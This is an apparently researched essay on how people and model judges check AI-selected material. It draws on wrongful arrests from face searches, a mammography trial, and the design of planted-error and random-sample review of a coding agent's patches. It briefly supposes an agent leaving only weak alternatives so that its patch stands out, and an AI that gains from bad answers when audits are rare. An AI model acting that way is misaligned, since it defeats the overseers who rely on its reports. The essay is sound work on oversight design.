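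When something was added or changed, the eight ordinary judges scored the flawed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time, counting each tie as half. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Asking the judges to look for missing information, asking eight times and averaging, and rewriting the instructions automatically did not produce a usable check.

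Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a specific question about each fact. The next table uses the published rates to compare two ordinary judges with two versions of this method. A pass means the judge raised no problem.

| Method | Complete notes passed | Notes with a missing fact passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
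|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that gives a score, averaged over eight attempts | 93.5% | 91.7% | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| Judge that answers yes or no once | 68.2% | 59.7% | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| List of facts, each checked separately | 97.3% | 75.4% | 1.3 | 9 |
| Same procedure in a single prompt | 93.8% | 63.1% | 1.5 | 6 |

A flag from either of the last two methods is fairly strong evidence that a fact is missing. But even the better method missed 63% of the omissions, so a pass is weak evidence that the note is complete. Neither method could reliably detect an omission when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere.

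The comparison slightly favours the new methods, because Fox and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing the results and allowed reasoning with the single prompt but not with the ordinary judges. The ordinary judges also all used the same model. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of the notes with missing facts and raised few false alarms, but it too was much better at detecting added or altered content.

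Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task and material were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that people and models might catch different mistakes.

Fox's method also requires the reviewer to have a complete source. With the full test log of the payment patch, a reviewer could list every failed test and check whether the agent's summary mentions each one. The reviewer couldn't make that list from the summary alone.

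Some models give a verdict even when the relevant evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) removed the evidence for 300 claims and left only passages written for other claims. A small model still judged 43 of the 300 claims true or false. It gave no verdict on the rest, perhaps because the remaining passages were about other claims. A set of relevant passages that all favour one side would be a harder test, since nothing in it would look out of place.

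*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the evidence shown to a model judge mainly determined which errors it detected, while its instructions mainly affected which ones it reported. Better instructions therefore can't make up for a selector that withholds the evidence. Giving the judge a processed summary of the evidence instead of the full source raised the share of errors it caught to 98%, but also produced 5.5 times as many false alarms.

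### When the judge drops one side

A judge that receives evidence on both sides may still give a verdict that reflects only one side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The models could label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The instructions explained when to use "conflicting" and gave three examples. Four models still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of the claims, and a panel of three models did so for 18.7%.

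One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. The exact rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not manage to check independently, and reasonable people might disagree about whether a narrow exception makes the evidence conflicting.

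Anyone who receives only the verdict "refuted" does not learn about the exception, so the model judge has selected what the next person sees. Xu then asked the models, in a new conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them answered yes in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier chosen a side. Asking a judge to report any evidence against its verdict might therefore recover some of what the verdict leaves out.

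## Records from policing and medicine

Xu's model judges left the evidence against their verdict out of what they passed on. Something similar can happen when a police investigation starts with a face search, because the detective decides which evidence a prosecutor and a judge see before they approve an arrest. Court papers from wrongful arrests in the United States show each step from the search to the warrant, including anything people learned that the software hadn't already used.

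The software selects a list of similar faces, and an analyst picks one of them as a lead. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), a Detroit police employee testified that a search could return up to 500 candidates. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, guessed that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. If his guess is even roughly right, nearly all the evidence against a suspect has to come from later steps.

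### A witness who had only seen the video

In 2018, someone stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. A face search using a blurry still from the shop's video returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police put Williams in a photo lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor, who picked him. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the ACLU, the civil rights organisation that represented Williams, the contractor had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the same video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for thirty hours.

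A lineup tests a witness's memory, but the contractor had no memory of the thief. The contractor could only repeat the software's comparison of a poor-quality video with a photograph, so the choice from the lineup added no new information about who was in the shop.

Nijeer Parks's case had even fewer steps. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Parks in 2019 after an officer confirmed a false match by eye, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit by another man, Robert Dillon. Parks had been miles away and had an alibi that the police could have verified. He spent ten days in jail and later settled his lawsuit. If the officer only compared pictures, the confirmation had the same weakness as the contractor's. Checking the alibi would have avoided that weakness because the alibi didn't depend on what Parks looked like.

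### An eyewitness shown a lookalike

Porcha Woodruff's case is harder to blame on a badly chosen witness. In January 2023, an armed man in Detroit stole a car from a driver who had just spent several hours with a woman he didn't know. The woman seemed to be an accomplice, and a petrol station camera recorded her returning the driver's phone the next day. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what followed.

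The face search used a low-quality still in which a hat covered the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. It returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed the list. The driver then picked Woodruff from a lineup and said he recognised her from the hours they had spent together.

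Unlike the contractor, the driver had a memory independent of the search, though it was imperfect because he had been drinking and thought the woman had drugged him. But even a good memory helps less when software has already looked for someone who resembles the culprit. In the simple lineup model described earlier, if half of all face-search leads were correct, an identification would raise the chance of guilt from 50% to only 58%, compared with 84% for a suspect whom the police found without using his looks.

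The lineup used a 2015 photograph of Woodruff, not the one the software had matched, but the witness still saw a picture of the same lookalike.

The police also had information that didn't come from Woodruff's face. The day before the lineup, a man they had caught driving the stolen car told them the woman was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. According to Woodruff's lawyers, Oliver didn't investigate further after the driver picked her photograph.

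A police captain and a prosecutor then approved the request for a warrant, and a magistrate signed it. By then, eight people, including the driver and Oliver, had chosen Woodruff or approved a step towards her arrest. Only the driver is known to have met the woman they were looking for. When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that they had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video did not look pregnant.

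### What the judge who signed the warrant saw

According to Robert Dillon's lawsuit, one search could have produced evidence for or against him, but the judge who approved his arrest never heard the result. No court has yet ruled on whether this account is true.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. The complaint alleges that police ran a face search on an officer's photographs of a computer screen showing the restaurant's video. A sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" between the man and Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Such a percentage measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. The sergeant allegedly did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

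The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure. She had told police that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times before, so she could recognise him without having heard the conversation. The complaint's objection that she had not witnessed the crime is therefore weak. But her memory also counted against the identification, because Dillon lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular. The warrant application reported the identification but, according to the complaint, omitted her statement that the man was a regular.

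The detective, Scott O'Connell, had also requested a search of licence-plate records for Dillon's two vehicles. It found neither in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is fairly weak evidence of innocence, because cameras don't cover every road and Dillon could have used another car. The search was still a useful test, because a record of his truck near the restaurant would have been strong evidence against him. Its result also could not depend on how much he looked like the man in the video.

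The application allegedly also omitted this result and a phone call in which Dillon denied ever visiting Jacksonville Beach and mentioned a scar from his hairline to his nose. It described the manager's choice as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading that would probably think there were two separate pieces of evidence against Dillon.

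A witness who remembers the culprit well may reject a lookalike, so an identification like this usually has some value. The complaint's claim that it "merely repeats" the match is therefore too strong. But the judge could not tell from the application how little value the identification might have.

Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The two local agencies told ABC they could not comment. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's face-search system, replied that its results are "never 'matches'" and that an officer must independently establish probable cause (reasonable grounds for an arrest).

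### What counts as corroboration

Woodruff's lawsuit against Oliver failed in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that when someone challenges a warrant as too weak on its face, a court considers only what the officer's written statement contains. An omission can matter, but only if the challenger shows that it was important and that the officer made it knowingly or recklessly. The court thought Oliver's failure to mention the tattoo might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough.

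The ACLU had argued that the face search tainted the lineup. The judge discussed this argument at length and found it far from trivial, but did not rule on it because Woodruff's side declined to adopt it. The ruling therefore does not establish that a face search followed by a lineup is sufficient grounds for an arrest.

A Kentucky case has gone further, but on a simpler question. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail over a cheque fraud after a false face match, and sued the detective. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit continue, writing that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused the detective immunity at this stage. Meredith saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the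 detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet tested the evidence. The ruling leaves open whether a lineup built around the match would count as corroboration.

Detroit agreed to limit how police use face-search leads when it settled with Williams in June 2024. The city also paid him $300,000, according to Ed White in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), police may not seek a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a lineup identification, and need "additional independent reliable evidence". They also need an independent reason to suspect someone before they hold a lineup.

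The second rule gives more protection than the first, because a witness normally sees a suspect only after evidence other than resemblance has pointed to them. The suspect is therefore more likely to be guilty before the lineup begins. In Woodruff's case, the police would have had to find such evidence first, and might have learned that she was pregnant while looking.

For four years, Detroit's agreement also bars the police from weakening several rules. They may not show a lineup to someone who did not witness the crime, as they did in Williams's case, or tell a witness that a face search produced the lead. The officer running the lineup must not know which person is the suspect. When a face search produces a lead, the analyst's report must describe the flaws in the original image and give the dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database.

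The agreement bars lineups that contain a photograph from a face search. Perhaps unintentionally, this seems to rule out Wells's suggestion, reported by Yuen, that police use lookalikes from a search in another region as fillers. Such fillers might protect an innocent suspect whom software found. The rule matters less if police already have strong independent evidence, because they then rely less on the lineup.

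### Two people looking at one match

When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from camera images, the European Union's AI Act bars anyone from acting on the identification until at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

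Two people who compare the same pair of pictures are only partly independent. A second person can catch a mistake that the first made through haste or inattention. But if an innocent man looks like the culprit in a blurry image, both may wrongly accept him as a match.

Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones. The second approval would multiply the odds of a true match by 4.5 if their errors were unrelated, but by only about 1.6 if their decisions had a correlation of 0.5 among true matches and also among false ones.

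The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the match may add even less. In Woodruff's case, three people in the same police unit endorsed the lead. If the analyst and the manager saw only her photograph beside the still, they could not have noticed that one of the other 72 candidates was a better match.

Detroit now requires two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on each lead, but still requires independent evidence before an arrest. That seems right, because several people can be convinced by a resemblance that phone records or an alibi could show to be a coincidence.

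### Wrongful arrests without a denominator

The *First Amended Complaint* reports 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half, a witness picked the innocent person from a photo lineup. These cases show that the failure happens, but not how often.

Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many arrests followed a face search and how many of the people arrested were guilty. Police rarely publish either number. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation that obtained records of face searches in more than 1,000 criminal cases over four years and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. Wrongly accused people who never learn of the search cannot report it as the cause, and those without a good alibi may also find it harder to prove that the match was false.

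The 15 cases also leave out successful uses. When a search leads to a guilty person who confesses, there is usually no lawsuit and little reason for a journalist to investigate. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these cases about whether face searches do more good than harm.

The figure for lineups has a similar gap. If a witness looks at a lineup that includes a false match and says "none of these", the police may drop the lead and the innocent person may never hear about it. A collection of wrongful arrests will therefore contain many witnesses who chose the wrong person and few who chose no one, even if such refusals are common.

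Detroit's settlement requires an audit that could fill part of this gap. It covers all arrests and warrants that followed a face-search lead between February 2017 and August 2023, including cases in which nobody complained. The auditors must record whether police held a lineup and whether they had independent evidence, and must notify prosecutors of cases where police had no such evidence. This would show how often police relied on the search and a lineup alone. But police may have arrested the right person even without independent evidence, so the audit would not measure how often the search was wrong.

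### A trial that counted the missed cancers

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested having AI decide which scans receive the second reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score. Most scans went to one radiologist each, and those with the highest scores went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it influenced both how much attention a scan received and where they looked.

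If the AI gave a tumour a low score and the radiologist agreed that the scan was normal, the records of the screening visit would show a correct result. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Doctors usually find these cancers after a woman notices a lump or another symptom. This can happen whatever score the AI gave, so interval cancers reveal mistakes that the AI and the radiologist shared.

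Some interval cancers occur under any system, because some tumours are invisible on a scan or grow quickly afterwards. The researchers therefore assigned women at random to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings without AI. The groups were so large that both should have contained about the same number of cancers, so a difference in the results could be attributed to the reading method or to chance. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

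| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists working with the AI found more cancers than those working without it, and raised no more false alarms. In both groups, a woman with cancer was about 50 times as likely to be called back for further tests as a woman without it. Interim results had also shown 44% fewer readings with the AI, so the gain did not come from extra work by radiologists.

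The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but not significantly so. The data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and they did, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that the usual method would have found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early could help the patient, but finding the second could lead to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

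The trial used one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, so a different system or less experienced staff might do worse. It also compared two whole screening procedures, and no group had the AI decide alone, so the results can't show how much the radiologists' judgement added to the AI's.

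## How to build and score a human check on AI-selected material

To find out what its reviewers add to its coding agent, a company needs some cases where it already knows the right verdict. Fillers serve this purpose in a police lineup. They and the lineup's other main parts have rough equivalents in AI oversight.

| Lineup | AI oversight | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The answer the AI favours | A suspect is guilty or innocent, but a patch can be partly right. |
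| Filler | An alternative known to be wrong | Police know from the start that a filler is innocent. Someone has to test a patch to know that it is faulty. |
| Witness's description | Requirements written before the AI made its selection | A witness remembers more than the description contains. A reviewer may know nothing beyond the requirements. |
| Culprit-absent lineup | A set in which every candidate is wrong | Police can't tell when they have one. A company can make one on purpose. |
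| Showup | Sign-off on a single answer | A witness has only a memory to consult. A reviewer can run the patch. |

A lineup also contains at most one culprit, but a bug can have several sound fixes. A reviewer who chooses a sound patch other than the agent's has not made a mistake, so someone must test every candidate patch before anyone can score the reviewer's choice.

### Measuring whether the AI's answer stands out

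Suppose a reviewer sees six patches for the payment bug, including the one the agent favours. In a mock-witness test, the company shows the six patches and the requirements to people who know nothing else about the bug and can't run the code, and asks them which patch the agent favours. The *functional size* of the set is 1 divided by the share of people who choose the favoured patch. If half of them choose it, compared with the one in six expected from a fair set, the functional size is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. A reviewer who is guessing is then as likely to choose the favoured patch as they would be with a fair set of two.

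Researchers often recommend at least 30 to 50 mock witnesses. With 40, the functional size in this example could plausibly be from 1.5 to 2.9.

Functional size does not depend on how people spread their choices over the fillers. Kruse and Schweinberger (2023), in *The Jena Eyewitness Research Stimuli (JERS)*, gave 130 people a description of a thief and a lineup of nine faces. Only nine people chose the thief, which gives a functional size of 14, more than the number of faces. But 76 people chose one of the same two fillers, and two other fillers received no choices. A second measure, *effective size*, is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each lineup member's share of the choices. It was 4.7 for this lineup, so only about half of the nine faces were plausible choices. In the patch example, effective size would be 3.3 if the remaining choices fell evenly on the other five patches.

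The test is harder to interpret for patches than for faces. A programmer might pick the agent's patch because it is better, whereas mock witnesses have no memory of the culprit to guide them. The company can reduce this problem by using sets where all six patches are faulty, though the agent's may still be the least bad.

The requirements should also be detailed. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, found that mock witnesses detected more bias with a detailed description of the culprit than with a brief one. Depending on the police force, between 33% and 68% of the real lineups they examined were biased towards the suspect, and in 20% the suspect drew less than a fair share of choices. An average across lineups could hide both problems.

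Mock witnesses may also notice a cue that real witnesses ignore. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, made fillers by blending pairs of photographs, which left slight visual flaws. Mock witnesses picked the suspect 47.5% of the time from these lineups and 25% of the time from lineups with unblended fillers. But the blended fillers did not make people who had watched the crime favour the suspect when they received ordinary instructions. The test can also miss bias, as it did with Carlson's lineup that scored as the fairest of four but produced many false identifications. A good result with mock witnesses therefore does not replace testing the reviewers themselves.

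### Planted errors

The company tests its reviewers on two kinds of six-patch set. In the first, only the agent's patch is sound. In the second, all six are faulty. Reviewers may approve the agent's patch, choose a different one or answer "none of these". Suppose they approve the agent's patch in 90% of the first kind of set and 60% of the second. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. If 80% of the agent's patches are normally sound, an approval raises the probability that a patch is sound to only 86%.

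With 50 sets of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.2 to 1.9. That is narrow enough to show that the reviewers do not simply approve whatever they are shown, but too wide to compare two fairly similar review procedures.

People checking a real coding agent's work did about as badly as these imaginary reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions, but people left the fault in 43 of 71 tasks (61%). Even if they had accepted every correct program, the likelihood ratio of their acceptance would have been only 1.65.

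Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the fault and 5.8 when they did not, though some of that difference is probably the time it took to fix the fault.

When a reviewer misses a planted error, the result doesn't show why. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a person can detect a problem only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants had the requirements and could run the code with any input, but many ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some misread evidence of it. Showing these participants how to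 choose a test that could expose the fault would probably have helped more than giving them more information.

### Choosing which errors to plant

The score depends heavily on which faults the company plants. Success rates in Dissanayake's experiment ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a company could make its reviewers look careful or careless just by choosing different faults. The most useful faults to plant are probably mistakes that the agent submitted and someone later discovered, because they have already passed through the agent's selection. They still won't include any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed.

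A randomly chosen faulty patch would make the agent's convincing mistakes seem easier to catch than they are. For a similar reason, *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* uses a particular innocent suspect in each culprit-absent lineup instead of estimating his risk of being chosen by dividing the wrong choices equally among the lineup members.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for making such cases. Someone first establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known error. Some reviewers then receive an ordinary request to look at the work, while others are told to audit it. If only the second group finds the error, the reviewers have the skill to catch it but don't use it in routine reviews. The procedure also requires recording the time taken and what each reviewer could access.

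Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake's experiment, some other tasks had a fault that made the supplied tests fail visibly. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after one of these, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After people saw how their first three programs had done, their success rate with hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of this.

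Reviewers also have less reason to look carefully when they rarely find errors. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with an AI that can gain by giving a bad answer and an auditor that loses some reward each time it checks. At the equilibrium of their basic model, the auditor's rewards determine how often the AI behaves well, and the AI's penalty determines how often the auditor checks. Suppose the auditor checks 40% of answers. If the difference between the AI's reward for a good answer and its payoff when caught giving a bad one doubles, the auditor checks only 20%, and the AI behaves no better. The equilibrium is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards throughout training. With human reviewers, a company could instead plant errors and give reviewers credit for catching them, so that they still have a reason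 to check carefully when the agent's own mistakes are rare.

A planted fault could reach customers, so the company needs a separate record of every planted patch and an automatic block on releasing one, even if the reviewer approves it.

### Separating detection, bias and guessing

The imaginary reviewers approved 60% of the faulty patches that the agent favoured, and a company would want to know why before changing anything. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2022) tests a way to separate the possible causes of a witness's choice in a lineup. In the model, a witness may detect the culprit. A witness who doesn't may choose the suspect because he stands out, which is called *biased selection*. For example, Marvin Anderson served fifteen years for a rape he did not commit after a witness saw his colour photograph beside six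 black-and-white ones. A witness who isn't swayed by such a cue may guess or choose nobody.

The chance of choosing the suspect is then:

Culprit present: d + (1 − d) × [b + (1 − b) × g ÷ n]

Culprit absent: (1 − a) × [b + (1 − b) × g ÷ n]

Here d is the chance of detecting the culprit, a is the chance of detecting that the culprit is absent, b is the chance of biased selection, g is the chance of guessing, and n is the number of people in the lineup. Filler choices and "none of these" answers provide the extra information needed to separate bias from guessing.

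Suppose that when all six patches are faulty, the reviewers choose one of the other five 25% of the time and answer "none" 15% of the time. If we also assume that they never recognise that all six are faulty, so a is zero, these figures fit a detection rate of 75%, a biased selection rate of 55% and a guessing rate of two thirds.

| Change to the review | Sound patches approved | Faulty patches approved | Likelihood ratio |
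|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Reviewers stop guessing | 89% | 55% | 1.6 |
| The agent's patch no longer stands out | 78% | 11% | 7 |

Warning reviewers not to guess would therefore achieve very little here. Removing the cues that identify the agent's preferred patch would make an approval much stronger evidence that a patch is sound, although reviewers would be no better at detecting sound patches. They would also approve fewer sound patches, because the cues had helped them choose the agent's patch when it was sound.

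Menne and colleagues reanalysed eight published sets of lineup data and found that each part of the model changed as expected. For example, detection was higher when witnesses had a better view of the culprit, and biased selection was higher when the lineup was unfair. This supports using the model for lineups. Code reviewers reason through a problem instead of recognising a face, so the model would need a similar test on code review before a company relied on it for that purpose.

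### Sampling what the AI discarded or did not flag

The six patches may be a poor selection from everything the agent wrote. Suppose the agent has discarded 10,000 patches over a year. The company picks 200 at random, tests them thoroughly, and finds 6 acceptable. That 3% rate implies about 300 acceptable patches among all the discards, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 640.

Lawyers do the same when software helps them search millions of documents before a trial. They call the share of relevant documents left in the unreviewed pile *elusion* and estimate it from a random sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how lawyers became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, because a sample that size is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a pile of a million documents, two percentage points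 is 20,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) suggests stating the size of the random sample instead of a margin of error.

Whether 300 good discards matter depends on what the agent was selecting. Discarding a sound patch does little harm if the submitted patch is also sound, but discarding the log of a second charge could hide the only evidence that the patch doesn't work.

Random review is most valuable when the AI decides whether a person sees an item at all. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 small changes, flags 500 as risky and merges the rest without review. Reviewers check all the flagged changes and find 50 faulty. They also check a random sample of 150 from the other 4,500 and find 3 faulty.

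The fault rate among the reviewed changes, 53 of 650 or 8.2%, is far too high an estimate for all 5,000 because the agent chose most of the reviewed changes for being risky. To correct this, the company divides each result by the change's chance of being reviewed. A flagged change counts once because it was certain to be reviewed, while an unflagged change that was reviewed counts 30 times because it had a 1 in 30 chance. The estimated total is 50 + (3 × 30), or 140 faulty changes in 5,000, which is 2.8%. The agent flagged only about 36% of them. The estimate is rough, because three faults in 150 changes are consistent with anything from about 20 to 260 faulty changes among those the agent merged unreviewed.

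The company can sample more heavily where it expects faults, such as in code that handles payments, and give those changes a smaller weight in the estimate. But every change must have some chance of review, the company must know that chance, and the agent must not be able to predict which changes will be drawn. Weighting can't correct for faults that reviewers miss, so the sampled changes need a more thorough check than the routine one. Otherwise, the estimate will omit the same faults that the routine check misses.

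An agent's accuracy alone does not show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Perhaps the second was better at flagging its own mistakes for human review. Randomly reviewing unflagged work measures that ability.

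### Design choices and their costs

Some ways to make a check more independent come from research on AI or other software, while others are only inferences from lineups.

| Choice | Main cost | Tested for AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives from someone other than the AI | Extra work, and the AI's answer may look different from the rest | No. Inferred from lineups and fingerprint experiments. |
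| Alternatives from the AI's own discards | Some may be right, and all may share one misunderstanding | No. Inferred from lineups. |
| A "none of these" option | Reviewers sometimes reject a set that contains the right answer | Partly, with face-search lists and image labels. |
| Judging before seeing the AI's view | Time, and a reviewer able to form a view | Partly, with people answering questions and with model judges. |
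| Hiding which answer the AI favours | Reviewers lose a clue that is usually right | Partly, in face matching. Otherwise inferred from lineups. |
| Planted errors | Reviewers' time, and the risk of releasing one | Yes, in a laboratory, as a way to measure reviewers. |
| Random review beyond what the AI flags | Most of the work reviewed will be fine | The statistics are standard, and lawyers use them. Not inferred from lineups. |

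Even the choices that have been tested were mostly tested under artificial conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on the subject is either conceptual or a controlled study of a contrived task, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in their jobs.

The agent's discarded patches can serve as alternatives. They take no extra work to produce and resemble the patch it chose, but the agent could leave only weak ones. Someone also needs to test them before they are used as fillers, because some may be sound. If 3% of discards are sound, a set with five of them has a 14% chance of including at least one sound patch. Alternatives from another model or a human programmer avoid some of the agent's misunderstandings, but differences in style could identify the agent's patch as clearly as Anderson's colour photograph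 identified him. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes a simple precaution that Dutch police take against this problem. Before the witness sees the lineup, four people who did not see the crime point out anyone who stands out, and the police replace those fillers.

Adding more alternatives does not help in proportion to their number. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* reports average effective sizes of 4.0 for lineups of six and 6.6 for lineups of twelve. In simulations from *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, extra fillers made no difference when they looked little like the culprit and the innocent suspect closely resembled the culprit.

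**Whether to use fillers.** The closest experiment to a reviewer comparing patches is probably one with fingerprints. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), 347 students compared a crime-scene print either with the suspect's print alone or with the suspect's print and three fillers, which were similar prints known not to match.

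| Result | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| True matches identified | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Innocent suspects wrongly matched | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match to the suspect | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of "no match", in favour of innocence | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Fillers made a match stronger evidence of guilt but made "no match" weaker evidence of innocence. Students who had fillers were also more overconfident, even though they learned of their mistake each time they chose a filler. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students had similar results. The weaker "no match" is a serious drawback for AI oversight, because a reviewer's main purpose is to stop faulty work.

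Rath and colleagues prefer an untested method in which an intermediary gives the examiner two pairs of prints, one from the case and one whose answer the intermediary knows, without saying which is which. A company could do the same by mixing planted patches into the reviewer's ordinary queue. The reviewer would still judge one patch at a time, and the company would still learn the error rate. This seems a better starting point than a lineup of patches, although the reviewer would have more patches to judge.

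Instructions affect how people use the **"none of these"** option. Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*, told some witnesses that the culprit was unlikely to be in the lineup, and these witnesses guessed less. Lineups of three with this warning led to more correct identifications than lineups of six with neutral instructions, and no more identifications of innocent suspects. If a company told reviewers that a set was unlikely to contain a sound patch when most sets did, it would be misleading them, and they would probably learn to ignore the warning. The company could make the warning true by planting many sets with no sound patch, but reviewing them would take considerable time.

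Reviewers who form a view before seeing the agent's answer cannot have copied it. In Recchia's experiment, people who did this were no more accurate on average, so the benefit may come from comparing the two verdicts and investigating when they differ, rather than from replacing the agent's answer with the reviewer's. Reviewers who can't solve the problem can't form their own answer first, but they can still write down beforehand what a sound patch must do.

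Showing reviewers the requirements beside the agent's finished work may not be enough to make their checks more accurate. In a user study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

A company that only wants the best patch may reasonably show reviewers which one the agent chose, but a company that wants to know whether to trust the agent should hide that choice. Showing candidates one at a time might also help. Steblay and Wells found that real witnesses identified suspects from biased lineups almost twice as often when they saw all the photographs together as when they saw them one by one. But seeing patches one at a time would make it harder for a reviewer to notice a useful difference between two fixes.

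The person running the check also should not know which patch the agent favours, and a computer should record every verdict. In a 2013 survey cited by Steblay and Wells, 37% of American police agencies said they wrote no report when a witness did not identify the suspect. A company's records should include the rejected patches that the agent revised and resubmitted.

**Adding a critic.** A company might also give the reviewer a second AI that looks for faults. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing before deployment whether their two conditions for a useful critic hold. The company can test both with planted errors if it records the critic's verdict, the reviewer's verdict, and what the reviewer did to check the critic's.
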